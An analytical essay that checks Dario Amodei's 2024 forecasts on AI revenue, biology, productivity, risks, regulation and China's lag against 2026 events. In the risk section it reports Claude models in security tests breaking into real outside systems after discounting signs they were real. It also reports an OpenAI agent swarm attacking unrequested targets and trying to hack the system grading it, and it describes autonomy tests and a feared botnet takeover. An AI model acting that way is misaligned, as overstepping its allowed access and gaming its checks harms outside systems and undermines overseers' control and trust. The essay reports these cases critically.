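According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed a yearly rate of $100 billion by July 2026. Professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year. If Amodei meant revenue for the whole industry, these two companies had reached the low end of his range almost exactly two years after he spoke. But he seems to have meant a single company, because he answered "Revenue for the company" when Tangen pressed him on the point. No AI developer was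 earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by July 2026.

Whether Anthropic gets there by mid-2027 depends on how fast its growth slows. To grow tenfold a year, revenue must rise about 78% a quarter. It rose about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. At the third-quarter pace, revenue would grow a little under fivefold a year, which would still bring it to a rate of about $100 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $215 billion in the second quarter of 2027, just inside his window. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) quotes the company telling investors, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates." Price cuts and discounts had already reduced growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

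This is one of the better forecasts in the interview. It was also simple, because Amodei extended a trend that was only a year or two old. Such new trends usually bend early, and this one had only begun to bend in the autumn of 2026.

### Medicine and productivity

Amodei was most hopeful about biology. He guessed that dozens of discoveries as important as CRISPR, or as the CAR-T treatments that have cured some cancers, were "lying around". He thought a million copies of a model as good as the scientists behind CRISPR and CAR-T could find them much faster. AI capable of such work might exist in two to three years, he thought, and the discoveries might follow around 2029, about five years after the interview. He expected treatments to need another five years to get through the regulatory system, which puts the approved drugs around 2034. He warned that he was "pulling things out of my hat".

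Only the first of those dates is close. Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, scores 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common early step in making a drug. Doing well on this test is far short of being a Nobel-level biologist. Anthropic also limits access because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. It passes many biology questions from ordinary users to weaker models, and researchers have to apply for the full version.

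By February 2026 Amodei was emphasizing the later steps more. He told Patel that Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and that polio still exists some 50 years after the vaccine. He thought the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the first model of that quality, or conceivably five.

Amodei's best-known number from this part of the interview, "one sixth of the whole economy", was an illustration of how large the effect of better health could be, not a forecast. He supposed that people could work ten years longer. Ten years added to a working life of fifty make up a sixth of the new total. For a career of forty years, the extra output would be a quarter of the old total, so the figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The gain would also build up slowly, as people put off retirement year by year. Amodei said only that he could "tell a story where it's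 possible", but Tangen turned the sixth into 15% and asked when it would happen.

Amodei declined to give a percentage for productivity. He imagined everyone having something like a chief of staff to deal with whatever landed on their desk. In February 2026 he estimated that coding models were speeding up work at Anthropic by 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel objected that experienced programmers in a study the previous year had felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that a company under Anthropic's commercial pressure could not fool itself about this. That is a weak answer, because the programmers in the study were fooled. However, both figures date from before the steepest rise in the Remote Labor Index. Neither measures a whole economy, where it is too early to see the effect he predicted. Large firms still have to get new tools past their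 lawyers and security staff, and Amodei told Patel that they adopt them many months after start-ups do.

### Prices, inequality and who profits

Amodei thought large productivity gains would tend to lower inflation, since a dollar would buy more. He gave no size or date, and when Tangen asked for one, he suggested that Tangen predict it. So far the clearest fall is in the price of AI, with Anthropic charging 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. It is too early to judge the effect on prices in general. AI could even raise inflation at first, because companies are spending heavily on chips and buildings now and the productivity gains come later.

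Amodei said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor unless people were "extremely deliberate" about it, but could narrow the gap if they handled it well. Almost any outcome would fit this forecast, and Tangen had asked about ten years' time, so it can't be judged in 2026.

Amodei feared that the gap might widen because Anthropic's most eager customers were other Silicon Valley companies. This could create a closed loop in which an AI company supplies an AI legal company, which supplies another technology company, while places such as sub-Saharan Africa get very little. He hoped that uses in health, education and government services would break the loop. Start-ups still had a lead over large firms in February 2026, which suggests that these uses had not yet done so. A model that costs $26.54 a task is also hard to afford in a poor country.

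Tangen's last question on the subject was who would make the most money. Amodei said everyone would share in the money, and there would be so much that it might not matter who made the most. But he ranked chip makers first, then AI companies, then the businesses that use AI. His prediction about chip makers has held up very well. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in net income in a single quarter, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, November 2026). Anthropic, which spends heavily on compute, has made an operating profit in only one of its past seven quarters. Investors have been quicker to reward it than customers. Before its share sale, it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

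## What did he say about dangers and regulation, and what followed?

Amodei told Tangen that severe dangers from AI might start to appear in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027", the same years he expected $10 billion training runs. That warning has held up fairly well. He also thought laws should come after companies had worked out good safety practices, but by 2026 he was asking for binding rules. His estimate that export controls could keep China two or three years behind looks wrong, at least for published models.

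### Misuse and unintended behaviour

In the Norges Bank Investment Management interview, Amodei divided catastrophic risks into two categories. The first was misuse, in which people use a model to do great harm, for example with biological weapons, cyberattacks or large influence campaigns during elections. The second was "autonomous, unintended behavior", in which the model does things nobody wanted. He expected this second risk to become more important as models began to act in the world.

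He had worried about control since 2016, when he and several colleagues wrote the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Neural networks are statistical systems, so their makers cannot fully predict how the networks will behave. His work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 convinced him that such systems would become powerful, and he concluded that controlling them would not be trivial.

Developers also can't see why a model does what it does, which makes the problem worse. Amodei guessed that researchers understood "maybe 3%" of how models work. They had found features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as hesitation or a genre of music. But they thought they had found only a small fraction of these, and they didn't know how features interact to produce behaviour. He compared this to brain scans, from which we can learn something about a person's brain but not exactly why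 they did a particular thing. The 3% is an impression rather than a measurement, because nobody knows how many features there are. When Tangen asked whether understanding was growing faster than the models' complexity, Amodei did not claim that it was.

### How Anthropic tested its models in 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of rules for testing its models for severe dangers and adding safeguards as the models grow more capable. Amodei said the company ran the tests whenever a new model used a certain amount more compute than an earlier one.

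To test for biological weapons risks, Anthropic gave the new model to outside specialists who did biosecurity work for the US government. (The firm appears in the machine transcript as "Griffin Biosciences", probably a mistake for Gryphon Scientific.) They looked for dangerous knowledge that is not on the internet. Tangen imagined them asking the model for a virus that would wipe out humanity. Amodei said they cared less about any one answer than about whether the model could help someone through a whole project lasting weeks. A model may provide several worrying facts and still be little use to a person who can't do the steps in between.

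Anthropic tested for autonomy by checking whether a model could train its own models, rent and use cloud computing power, open accounts and make payments. A model that could do all of this might keep itself running without its developer.

The results were similar for both risks. Each new model did better than the last on parts of the task, but Amodei said "we're not there yet". He said concerns "may start to arise" between 2025 and 2027, but added that he could not predict the future.

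### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's worries about biology came within the first year. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to release a model that had passed a danger threshold only with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 because of the risk that a model could help people make biological or chemical weapons, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. It did so as a precaution, because it had not established that the model, Claude Opus 4, was over the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

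In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity". He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomy might come not long after. He wanted mandatory tests for four risks, which did not include elections.

Some models also clearly behaved in unintended ways. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The models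 were still trying to do the work they had been given, so these cases fall well short of a model setting itself up independently of its developer.

An incident at OpenAI alarmed Amodei more. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

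The Responsible Scaling Policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A company reaches it when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier rate, as long as AI's work plausibly accounts for much of the gain and the trend seems likely to continue. In its amended S-1 of 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it filed another amendment saying that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

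Anthropic based that decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up 1.97-fold, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Outsiders can't fully check the decision because Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts.

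Amodei's dates were good, but his forecast was easy to satisfy because he said only that concerns might start to arise. Even a precaution or a harmless accident would fulfill that forecast. The model-driven catastrophes he feared have not happened.

### The case for regulating last

When Tangen asked how to regulate AI, Amodei described a sequence that starts with one company writing a safety policy for itself, as Anthropic did in September 2023. Others adopt similar policies, as Google and OpenAI had by mid-2024, and they all experiment until they agree on what works. Once perhaps 80% of companies follow the same practice, the law forces the other 20% to do so and ensures that companies tell the truth about it. He didn't think regulation was good at inventing new concepts.

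His evidence was Anthropic's own experience. Within nine months, the company had run into questions its policy didn't cover, such as when it could run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model. Anthropic could rewrite the policy itself. But if an outside body had written the rules and been slow to change them, they might have been a heavy burden without addressing the real risks. People might then have decided that talk of catastrophe was nonsense.

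He had the same worry about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks. He told Tangen that parts of it resembled Anthropic's policy and that something like it could be good "at some point", but he wondered whether it came too early. The governor vetoed it that September. Amodei later wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" about the bill.

This advice fits badly with his own forecast. If severe dangers could arise as early as 2025, and Congress can take several years to act, waiting for consensus would probably mean passing a law after the dangers had arisen. In June 2026 he worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Amodei defends the delay by saying that nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 what form the risks would take. He argues that a company given a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95% of its compliance effort into things that matter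 little. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a statute, but a weaker reason not to set up a testing agency that can revise its own tests, which is close to what he now proposes.

Anthropic also changed its own safety rules in ways he had not mentioned to Tangen. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions by July 2026. In the February 2026 revision, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explains that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

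In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to retain promises it would not follow. But GovAI was concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That would be the opposite of the "race to the top" Amodei had told Tangen he hoped for, in which one company's high standards lead others to raise theirs.

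### What he asks for now

In 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety information. By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was not enough. He wanted outside testers to check powerful models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. He compared this to the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs, and had already cited cars and aircraft to Tangen as examples of regulation that had gone reasonably well.

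Amodei (2026) went further that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that includes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the outline would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and let the government block training as well as release.

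This reverses his 2024 position on more than timing. He had wanted the law to enforce what most companies were already doing, but no such consensus exists on a 60-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has adopted only an experimental 14-day version. Amodei is now asking legislators to require something new, which he had thought they did badly.

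In his September essay, he gave two reasons for the hurry. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and the OpenAI incident had shown him what a badly behaved swarm could do. A voluntary promise doesn't bind companies that don't make it. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote in November.

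He still opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would delay great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely. In his view, calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

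### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. He argued that the requirements impose fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb, but that don't work for the many small custom models businesses use. He would rather rely on product liability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

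Anthropic's earlier proposals largely address the point about small models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A business that adapts a small model for its staff would fall far below those limits. The exemption has a drawback, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Liability is a poor substitute for regulation when it comes to the risks Amodei has in mind, since courts act after the harm and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

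The harder objection is that a slowdown that binds everyone could help keep Amodei's company, Anthropic, in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Amodei's best reply is that Anthropic, acting alone, put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, in a field where he says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

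Anthropic's lobbying gives critics better evidence. In October 2026 a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Yet Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework released with Amodei's June essay, opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor is asking for. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to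 go further in most areas.

### How far behind is China?

Amodei told Tangen that it would be very dangerous if autocratic governments led in AI. He thought that restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Russia and China could keep them "maybe two or three years" behind, if the US government handled it well.

The gap in 2026 was much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at about twice that. Epoch compared downloadable models with closed ones rather than comparing countries, but the best downloadable models are Chinese.

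Both estimates compare published models. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap may be wider, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Even using Epoch's figure and assuming that Chinese companies have held nothing back, the gap would be two years only if the unreleased American models were roughly a year and a half ahead of the published ones. There is no sign that they are that far ahead.

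Amodei could reply that the United States made the wrong choices. In June 2026 he credited export controls with much of the American lead and wanted governments to tighten them. Blaming American choices would make his claim hard to refute, but planning around a lead of two or three years would still have been a mistake.

The short lead also complicates his case for slowing down. He wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability, but he also wants to keep the American lead. If China is only months behind, a slowdown that long would use up the lead unless China slowed down too or tighter controls held it back. His September plan includes both international coordination and export controls, but the cooperation he could point to by November was limited to an incident hotline between the two governments and a promise to encourage more cooperation.
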